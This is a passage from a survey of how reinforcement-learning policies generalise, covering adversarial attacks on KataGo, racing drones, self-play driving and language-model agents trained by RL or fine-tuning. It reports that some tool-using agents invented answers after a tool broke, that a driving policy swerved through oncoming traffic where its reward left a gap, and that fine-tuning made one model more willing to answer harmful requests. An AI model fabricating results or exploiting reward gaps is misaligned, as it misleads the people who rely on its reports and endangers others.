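But the transformer had only 563 days of training on a single graphics processor, compared with tens of thousands for KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would learn to handle rings. The attack also took more than four times as much computing power as training the transformer, including the earlier training that the attacker built on.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. If both players wrongly treat rings as safe, neither tries to capture one, so their games contain little that would correct the error. This argument rests mostly on ruling out other causes, since they didn't train the same network without self-play to see whether the weakness disappeared.

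The networks trained on many rings, through Wu's extra positions and the nine rounds. Each learned to handle those rings but failed on slightly different ones that a human would find just as easy to defend against. A shortage of examples therefore can't fully explain the failures. The networks seem to have learned particular versions of the attack instead of the general idea that a ring can be captured.

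Training with more varied agents might help, as it did in Overcooked. Wang and colleagues suggest training with populations of agents, or with methods that already work in poker and the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues add that finding new attacks takes the most computing power. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

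KataGo has continued to improve. The KataGo training site announced large new networks in March and April 2026, and the April network now also generates self-play games. In August 2026 the project released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, an online analysis service, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

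Circular groups are still among the weaknesses of Go programs, according to Go Magic's 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. AI Sensei reports no tests against trained attackers, and better analysis of ordinary games doesn't show that the problem is gone.

KataGo is very strong in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) covers a September match in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time because humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. He won 2–1. The researcher who had learned the ring attack gave an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still won.

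### Does the worst case predict ordinary failures?

KataGo's 97% loss rate against a trained attacker is almost useless for predicting how often it will lose to someone who is just playing Go. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before they did. The defender trained in the nine rounds resisted the old attacks much better than the undefended network did, but it lost to that network in normal games.

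The worst case matters more once other people know about it. A ring attack is a general strategy that people can learn from game records and use against programs they can't inspect, and online players later found new versions. For a program whose opponents want it to fail, such as one that trades on a financial market, the attacker's win rate may be the more relevant number. If nobody has a reason to attack the program, engineers would learn more from testing it against a sample of the opponents it will meet.

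An attack can also serve as a way of finding mistakes. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MADRID, which searches for bad starting positions instead of bad opponents. The target was TiZero, a trained policy for a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and works as follows:

1. Take a stored starting position and change it slightly.
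2. Estimate TiZero's regret there, meaning how much better a reference policy does from the same position.
3. Store the new position if its regret is higher than that of the one already in its cell.
4. Repeat, using several reference policies.

Storing positions by cell produces a map of weaknesses across the whole pitch, including situations where TiZero mishandles the offside rule. But MADRID will miss a mistake that all the reference policies share. For example, reference policies that all treated rings as safe would not have revealed KataGo's problem.

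### Taking away legal moves

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied an attacker that removes some of a player's legal actions before the player chooses. In practice, actions can disappear when a motor breaks or an online service shuts down. In the largest of the simplified poker games, a player trained with deep Q-learning lost 0.09 per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when actions disappeared at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which ones to remove.

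The attacker does most damage by removing good actions at decisions that come up often. If removing the best action at decision h forces the player to take action f, the loss is roughly

ρ(h) × [Q(h, best) − Q(h, f)]

where ρ(h) is the probability of reaching the decision and Q is the expected return of an action there. If a decision comes up in 20% of hands and the forced action costs 3 points, for example, the player loses about 0.6 points per hand.

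Part of the difference between the trained attacker and random removal could come from how many decisions each affects. Kujur checked this in a smaller poker game by restricting actions at the same number of decisions for both. The player still lost 2.32 per hand against the trained attacker and 1.03 under random removal.

The player kept learning for 10,000 hands with actions missing, so these are not zero-shot results. They also don't show how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided, since a player with only one action left has no choice to make. In a grid game where the player has to reach a goal without being caught, permanently removing the "up" action barely changed the average reward (0.71, compared with 0.70 with every action), because the player learned to go around. When the attacker could choose a different action to remove in each position, the average fell to −0.58.

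## Racing drones and simulated cars: training alone or against others

Unlike a Go program, which trains on the game it will later play, a racing drone trains in a simulator that only approximates the air, the motors and the camera. On race day, another drone may also be in its way. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift alone in simulation and then raced it against three human champions. The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. A lap was 75 metres long with seven square gates, and the first to complete three laps won. The human pilots, who steer by live video from their drone, had a week to practise on the track.

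### Fifty seconds of real flight

Swift's perception system combines camera images, motion sensors and a map of the gates into an estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation. The policy, a network with two layers of 128 units, turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. Kaufmann and colleagues trained it with PPO, mainly on a reward for progress:

progress = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

where dₜ is the distance to the next gate at step t. Smaller terms reward smooth flight and keeping the gate in view, and a crash costs 5 points.

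This training took 50 minutes on one workstation, but the simulator differed from reality in two ways. At racing speed the camera image blurs and the position estimate drifts, which is an observation shift. The air also pushes the drone in ways the simulator left out, which is a dynamics shift. The team corrected both with a small amount of real data:

1. Fly the policy around the real track for about 50 seconds, while external motion-capture cameras measure exactly where the drone is.
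2. Compare the onboard estimates with these measurements to get the perception errors.
3. Compare the drone's real accelerations with the simulator's predictions to get the dynamics errors.
4. Add both kinds of error to the simulator and continue training there.

The perception errors were partly random, so the team fitted a statistical model that produces a new, plausible pattern of drift for each simulated run. The dynamics errors were largely repeatable, so the simulator finds the five most similar recorded moments and uses their errors.

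In simulated tests, Kaufmann and colleagues added realistic aerodynamics, the recorded perception errors, or both. A policy trained in the plain simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path all failed to complete a single lap under any of these changes. Swift completed the track every time, with slightly slower laps. It had an advantage because only Swift had real data. When the others also received the model of perception errors, they got further, but only Swift finished reliably.

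Swift's weights were frozen during the races, but its training had already included data from the same track, drone and sensors. The main difference was that it had trained without an opponent.

### Swift's ten losses

Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from flying slower than the opponent. It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time.

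The policy had no information about the other drone, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. Human pilots with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. The four collisions don't prove that training against opponents would have changed the outcome of those races. A human pilot may have caused some of the collisions, and such training would have helped little when the policy couldn't detect the other drone.

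Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that human pilots can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, whereas Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. Humans also cope with changed lighting, but Swift's perception can fail if the track looks different from how it did in training. The researchers suggest training the gate detector and the model of perception errors in more varied conditions.

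Fifteen wins in 25 races is compatible with a true win rate from about 40% to 80%, even if we treat the races as independent. The evidence on speed is much stronger because it includes more than 300 laps from each pilot.

### Training to win

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) asked whether a drone needs a progress reward. Their alternative reward gives 10 points for passing a gate while ahead of the rival, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap while ahead, with small penalties for crashes and fast rotation.

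They trained 32-gram drones with each of the two rewards, both alone and against a rival, which gave four policies. All four policies used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. There were two tracks, a figure-eight and a more complex one, each with and without obstacles. The table shows how often the two policies trained alone completed three laps in simulation, over 50 attempts per track.

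| Track | Trained alone for progress | Trained alone with the winning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex | 98% | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

To get past the obstacles, a drone must first fly away from the next gate. Under the progress reward, it loses points for every metre it flies away from the gate and recovers them only once it is past the obstacle, so training can get stuck before the drone learns the way round.

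The policy trained to beat a rival did best in simulated races. Against the policy trained alone with a progress reward, it won all 50 races on the clear figure-eight and 42 of 50 on the clear complex track. It won 91% of races across all tracks and opponents, though it had met none of these opponents in training. On the figure-eight, it won only 62% against the policy trained alone with the winning reward and 66% against the one trained with a rival and a progress reward. Pasumarti and colleagues say this was often because the opponent flew into it or behaved erratically.

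One policy was trained to beat a rival, and the other was trained alone for progress. Neither crashed in simulation on the tracks used for the transfer test. In real flight, the policy trained to beat a rival had fewer collisions per attempted lap, and its average speed was closer to its simulated speed (a difference of 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the progress policy). It was also the only policy to complete the real figure-eight with obstacles. On the real complex track, it won two of three races against the progress policy, and the third was a draw after a collision.

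The policy trained with a rival and a progress reward flew badly on a real drone and lost to the other opponents, but all three of its races against the policy trained to win were draws. The drone trained to win crashed twice when it had a clear lead and once at the start, as both drones rushed for the central gate. These crashes resemble the simulated runner's trip in response to a fallen blocker, except that nobody had trained this opponent to cause crashes. When a drone flies oddly because its policy handles real air poorly, the drone beside it faces a co-player shift. This shift can easily be absent from a simulated race between the same two policies.

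### Was it the rival or the reward?

Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that policies trained by competing for a simple reward transfer better to real drones. But their transfer test compared a policy trained alone and rewarded for progress with one trained against a rival and rewarded for winning. Either the different reward or the presence of a rival could explain why the second policy lost less speed and crashed less often.

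The simulated races better separate the effect of the rival from the effect of the reward. When the drone was rewarded for winning, adding a rival generally produced a stronger racer. Adding one didn't help when the drone was rewarded for progress, and even with an extra reward for overtaking, the policy often lost more races than the one trained alone. A rival is therefore not enough by itself, and its value seems to depend on what the drone is rewarded for.

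Even with the same winning reward, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of a rival. A drone flying alone presumably always counts as being ahead, so it gets full points however slowly it flies and has little incentive to hurry. This fits its lap time of 5.29 seconds on the clear figure-eight, compared with 4.76 for the progress policy. With a rival, the drone must fly fast enough to stay ahead. Training a drone alone to beat a recorded lap time that gets faster as the drone improves would help separate the pressure to be fast from the rival's physical presence. If that policy transferred as well as one trained against a rival, the physical presence would matter less than the pressure.

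Training against others also taught the drone to slow down when its points were safe. It averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed, when Swift would have kept flying as fast as it could.

### Four drones on one track

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four real drones at a time on Swift's track layout. They also compared several training methods in 64,000 simulated races. Policies trained alone were the fastest, with an average lap of 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most races. When four identical copies raced each other, they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate because they all flew the same line.

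Drones trained together with independent PPO almost never collided with one another. They had settled on complementary lines through the gates. But when each drone raced against copies of itself, average completion fell to about 60% of the race. As in Overcooked, the drones had learned to work with particular partners.

The best method, league-play, trained a policy against its own earlier versions and a fixed set of policies from the other two kinds of training. It had the highest completion rate and an average lap of 4.96 seconds, only 0.03 seconds slower than policies trained alone. Part of its advantage may come from the test races including the kinds of opponents it had trained against. The policies trained alone had no information about other drones, so their collisions can't be attributed only to a lack of practice against opponents. These policies still took first place most often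 and could be the better choice if only winning matters.

The real races put the league-play policy against Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion.

| Race | Races flown | Average share completed, policy | Average share completed, Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three policies against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper had completed all ten of his solo time trials, so the low figures don't mean he couldn't fly the track. Geles and colleagues observed that he was usually behind and took increasing risks to catch up. The usual simulated opponent doesn't take more risks when it is losing to a faster machine.

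Nine races against a human are too few to show that training with opponents made collisions with people rarer. A policy and Schaepper made contact in mid-air once in the five one-against-one races and never in the other four, while Swift had lost 4 of 25 races through such collisions. The two rates are close, and both samples are small. The equipment also differed, because Swift relied on its own camera while the newer drones received every racer's position from a motion-capture system. The claim that league-play halves collisions is based on the simulated races.

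### Crashes the simulator did not predict

In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) had no motion capture. Their drone competed in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 with a single camera and motion sensors, in a hall where the organisers banned precise measurement of the track. The Swift team had measured errors in the dynamics and added them to the simulator. Bahnam and colleagues instead relied on domain randomisation, varying most of the simulated drone's physical properties by 40 to 50% for most of their policies. This worked on a real drone, although randomisation had failed in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated comparison. However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) attributes low success rates in some earlier work on racing around obstacles to excessive randomisation.

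Bahnam and colleagues tested each of their policies in 100 simulated runs with randomised physics. The simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates did not predict real crashes well, because the simulator didn't reproduce the errors in the camera-based position estimate. A team choosing between a fast policy and a safe one could therefore use the simulator to estimate the gain in speed, but not the added risk of a crash.

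The drone won the knockout tournament against three human world champions. The published results list no finishing time for any of the three in their heats against it, or for the drone in the final. Its best time of 16.56 seconds was well ahead of the human times, but three heats are too few to estimate reliably how often it would win, since a competitor with an even chance in each heat would win all three one time in eight. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, it came third despite flying more than twice as fast as the slowest, because it had no way of avoiding collisions.

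### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometres among copies

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely among copies of itself, in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Each simulated world had up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

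Identical copies could easily have settled into one style of driving, so the researchers varied what each copy controlled and wanted:

- Vehicles ranged from 0.8 to 7 metres in length, roughly from a pedestrian to a large van, and differed in how strongly they responded to steering and throttle.
- Each road user had its own destination and up to three points to pass on the way.
- The penalties for collisions, red lights, discomfort and leaving the lane differed from one copy to the next. Some drove cautiously, some ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic.
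- Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

Each copy receives its own settings as inputs but not those of the others, so it has to cope with a van without knowing where it is going or whether it will stop at red lights. At test time, the researchers choose settings for a careful driver, and the network drives carefully while benefiting from having practised among reckless drivers. *SHRED* (2026) points out that the variety is limited because every road user in GIGAFLOW, including the pedestrians, moves according to the same model of a vehicle and gets its goals in the same way.

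The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on three outside benchmarks. CARLA uses long routes with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes reconstructed from recorded traffic.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

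These scores are out of 100, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised their own formula for the Waymax score. GIGAFLOW's training maps were stretched, sheared and flipped versions of CARLA's, so nuPlan and Waymax, which use real street maps, are harder tests of generalisation. However, most of the other cars in those two benchmarks follow simple rules for keeping their distance, so no human driver responds to the policy's actions.

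The policy drove about three million kilometres between incidents in its own simulator. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the policy was tested in self-play, among 50 copies all set to drive safely, while people share the road with strangers. The researchers say that claims about physical driving have to wait for methods that transfer the policy to real cars.

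The benchmark scores also don't show how much self-play contributed. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car with training it alongside up to ten copies, using the same simulator and PPO objective. Self-play gave no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates. Ten copies are far fewer than 150, so a benefit might appear in denser traffic. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found a benefit for policies that drive from camera images, but these policies learned by imitating a GIGAFLOW-trained teacher, and each extra car supplied extra training data.

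### Who gives way?

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a policy in a real car. Their two models scored between 17 and 30 on CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. Both models were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, had at most 630 years of simulated driving, and did not train on CARLA's maps, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

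Even moving between two simulators changed the driving dynamics. The models made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers varied the strength of the cars' steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the models the values. Differences in the rules caused other losses. In most of the red-light violations the researchers examined, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA penalises and the training simulator did not. In 16%, the car avoided the line by swerving through the oncoming lane. Training had not penalised this manoeuvre either, so it reflected a flaw in the reward rather than a failure to generalise.

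The researchers also built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide unless one slowed down. Both cars ran the same policy, and they never crashed. But in 59% of scenes, the car on the main road yielded to the car on the side road, which should have waited. Hiding the stop lines changed which car yielded in only one scene.

When all the cars run copies of one policy, it doesn't matter which car gives way as long as they agree. But human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait for the car on the main road. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that self-play can produce drivers that collect high rewards but can't coordinate safely with people. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human driving data for rules like this one, because they have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded, and so can't reward yielding directly.

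## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Except for the robot models built on pretrained networks, the policies described so far learned nearly everything from the task itself. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, and often train it further on example answers. They then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks with a checkable result, such as solving a maths problem or finding a product in an online shop.

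### Text as observation and action

A language model produces one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token could count as an action, but for agents it is usually more convenient to count a whole reply. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, write the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), where

hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

is the history up to step t. It contains the user's request q, the agent's earlier actions, such as calls to a software tool, and the observations that came back. Because the history grows, an agent with frozen weights can still change course after an error message.

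The three kinds of shift carry over as follows:

- Observation shift: a user words the same request differently, or a tool returns the same data in another format.
- Dynamics shift: the same tool call has a different effect. In one of Lv and colleagues' tests, a tool that used to multiply a price by 0.5 multiplies it by 0.1. Renaming a tool also belongs here, because calls to the old name now fail.
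- Co-player shift: a different customer, negotiator or opponent writes the other side of the conversation.

These changes differ from stronger gravity in HalfCheetah because the prompt often contains the new tool description or rules, so the agent observes the context. If it still fails, one likely reason is that it learned during training to disregard that part of the prompt.

### Cards and street corners

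*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model is given four playing cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, for example, 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 works under the training rule. Under the test rule the same sum gives 27, and a correct answer is 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. A correct formula earns 5 points, and a wrong or illegal one loses between 1 and 3. The model has up to five attempts, and after each one a checking program reports what was wrong.

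The other task, V-IRL, is to follow written directions through real city streets. In training, the model gives its turns as compass directions, such as "northeast", but in the test it has to use relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and an image version, and the image versions are also used to test visual changes. In the card task, the model trains on black suits and is tested on red ones. In V-IRL, it trains on routes in New York and is tested on 18 routes in nine cities.

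Chu and colleagues first gave the model supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained the resulting model further with either SFT or PPO, using equal computation for each. The table gives percentage scores under the changed conditions. For new direction words, the score is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Test | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
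| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Streets as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Streets as images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Streets as images, other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. But the gains with new card values are small, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands. Single-step accuracy also overstates how well the policies navigate whole routes. If errors were independent, a policy with 91.8% accuracy would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time, and one with 45% accuracy about once in 3,000 attempts. With images and new direction words, neither method completed more than 1% of routes. The percentages for other cities correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes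 out of 18, so that test is small, but the difference is too large to be explained by one or two chance successes.

The table doesn't give generalisation gaps, because Chu and colleagues show the scores under training conditions only as curves. They single out the card game with images as a task on which SFT did worse than reinforcement learning even under training conditions. SFT's score on it stayed below about 30% at every learning rate they tried. SFT also made the model worse at reading the cards, while reinforcement learning made it better. The researchers suspect that SFT fits the many reasoning tokens in the example answers and neglects the few that record which cards are on the table.

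The checking program also helped. In the text card game, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new rule by only 0.48 percentage points with one attempt per hand, but by 5.99 points with ten.

The model still needed some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. Too much SFT also caused failure, as reinforcement learning could not restore accuracy from a checkpoint that scored below 1% under the new direction words. The amount of SFT needed varies by model, and the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that SFT before reinforcement learning helps only under some conditions.

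### The method or the examples?

Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that contained mistakes and corrections. It did no better, and they concluded that memorisation comes from the method, not the data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, dispute this using the same card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

They suspected that the model had learned to ignore the rules because the rules never varied in training. To check, they built a version of the game that gave new card values but scored answers by the old ones. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on answers alone, solved 68% of hands in this version, almost as many as the 71% it solved under the training rule, so it was still using the old card values.

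The remedy was to vary the card values in training and state them in each prompt, which is domain randomisation applied to the instructions. Lin and colleagues also trained models on examples that included the reasoning behind each answer. These are Llama's success rates in the card game, in percent:

| Training | Training rule | All face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
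|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, with reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Training on varied rules alone taught the model to read the instructions but not to calculate with numbers above 10. With reasoning added, performance fell by a relative 8% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 17% for reinforcement learning when the face cards became 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning still did better with five cards, although SFT did better there on a Qwen model.

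The reasoning examples came from a model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so their SFT models may have inherited some of the benefits of that training. They also don't report results for reinforcement learning with varied rules, which would have been the fairest comparison for their best SFT model.

The newest challenge raises the same issue. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT used the same number of samples, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did about as well. It did better still when 90% of the samples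 came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, but this recipe requires doing the reinforcement learning first.

Stopping training too early can also make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that scores outside maths often fell at first and recovered only with longer training. After eight passes through some 20,000 worked maths solutions, Qwen3-14B's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. The model also became more willing to answer harmful requests. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the worked solutions but not the useful habits in them. This is a reason for caution about this debate, since most of the experiments use small open models.

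Chu and colleagues' claim that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" holds for SFT on narrow, unvarying examples, but not for the two methods in general.

### Self-play on three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with only three cards) and a simple trading negotiation. One network played both sides, and the reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

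The two sides of a game rarely have equal chances, so the method keeps a running average b of the returns for each game and role, and trains on the difference

A = R − b

where R is the result. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the network gets less credit for winning from the better seat. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

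Liu and colleagues then tested the model on three unfamiliar games against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash. In Snake, players steer growing snakes around a board. In Pig Dice, they decide when to stop rolling. Truth and Deception is a game of persuasion. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
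| Self-play on tic-tac-toe only | 28.1 | 97.6 | 79.9 |
| Self-play on all three games | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |

Self-play improved the base model greatly. But the instruction-tuned model in the last row, which has had ordinary training in following requests, did nearly as well without playing any of the training games. Much of what self-play taught the base model may therefore have been how to read the rules and reply in a valid form.

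A win rate against one opponent can also be a very poor guide to results against others. The model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini, but 1.1% of those against the models trained only on tic-tac-toe or poker.

Self-play also helped outside games. Over eight tests of maths and general reasoning, it raised Qwen3-4B's average from 34.0 to 44.5, while SFT on 25,000 games won by a larger model raised it only to 39.7. Models that had already had extensive post-training gained much less from self-play, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improving by 2.0 points and a distilled DeepSeek model by 1.4.

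Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against opponents that never changed. A fixed opponent is part of the environment, so this nearly compares single-agent with multi-agent training on the same games. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. The model improved at first against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite but then levelled off, and its reasoning improved less than with self-play.

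The researchers say the model trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit it. They cite its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, which rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model stayed between 50% and 52% against a slightly earlier version of itself. These win rates are weak support, because real improvement would also raise the win rate against a fixed opponent, and a player that meets a near copy of itself will win about half its games whether or not it is learning. The difference in reasoning scores is better evidence that the changing opponent mattered. But each fixed-opponent run used only one opponent, and training against a varied set of frozen opponents, as fictitious co-play does with partners, might have closed some of the gap.

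All three training games are competitive, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models would develop the private conventions that spoiled cooperation in Overcooked.

### Held-out environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in four others with different background knowledge, observations and available actions. The five environments are WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; ALFWorld, where it does household tasks; and BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a grid world. The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

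| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised an agent's score by 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, but by only 3.4 points in the others. Skills transferred much better between tasks within the same environment. An agent trained only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

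The average effect was small, but some individual effects were large, in both directions. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, apparently because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score by almost two thirds. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. The damage persisted when they trained on TextCraft first and BabyAI second. Training on all five environments in turn gave results similar to training on a mixture of them, and mostly preserved the earlier skills.

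Agents can generalize better from less realistic training environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that Sokoban prepared agents for SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, better than the more realistic ALFWorld did. Environments transferred better when they required more planning and gave the agent more information to process. Having the agent write out its reasoning during training also improved transfer, as did small random changes to the environment's state.

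Broader training environments have produced clearer gains. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained an agent in a simulated customer-support business, and its success rate on Toolathlon, a benchmark with 604 tools from other kinds of software, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on about 2,000 tasks filtered from a collection spanning 1,000 synthetic environments, and its scores on two outside tests of tool use rose by 7.8 and 9.8 points.

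### Renamed tools and impossible tasks

Lv and colleagues changed one condition at a time in a small simulated map service with twelve tools, whereas moving an agent to a new environment changes many at once. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, until it did well under ordinary conditions.

The agent trained by reinforcement learning held up better than the one trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the tools had random names, a pricing rule changed, or an outdated tool directed the agent to its replacement. The SFT agent often treated the redirection as a successful result and made up the rest. Both agents failed badly when two dependent steps had to be done in reverse order, even though the documentation stated the new order. They had apparently learned a fixed sequence of calls.

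Neither agent was good at giving up on impossible tasks. When an essential tool broke and no alternative existed, the SFT agent usually ignored the error, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning typically acknowledged it and then invented an answer. Every task in the latter's training had a correct answer, and the agent was rewarded for giving it, so training never taught it when to stop. As in CoinRun, where the coin never moved during training, the training conditions were consistent with more than one aim.

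Lv and colleagues reduced these failures in the SFT agent by adding redirections, broken tools and reworded tool descriptions to 30% of its training examples. A redirected tool then lowered accuracy by 5.3 points instead of 45.3, and the agent correctly refused 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. They generated these examples without using the test's specific variations, but the types of disturbance were much the same, so the test was only partly out-of-distribution.

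*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) sets a harder test by adding a cheaper or faster tool under a new name, so that the familiar tool becomes the worse choice. Its training method gives an agent the same task through several interfaces and penalises inconsistent behaviour between them. Like the other studies of tools and environments here, it changes the software but not the people or agents that the trained agent interacts with, so there is little evidence on how well these agents cope with new partners.

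### What is out-of-distribution after pretraining?

An experimenter can list every condition a HalfCheetah policy met in training, but nobody can do this for a language model. Chu and colleagues' test with "left" and "right" is outside the distribution of their own training, although both words are surely common in Llama's pretraining text. That would explain how the model already chose 80.8% of steps correctly in the text version before reinforcement learning began. The pretraining text very likely also included the idea of counting a king as 13.

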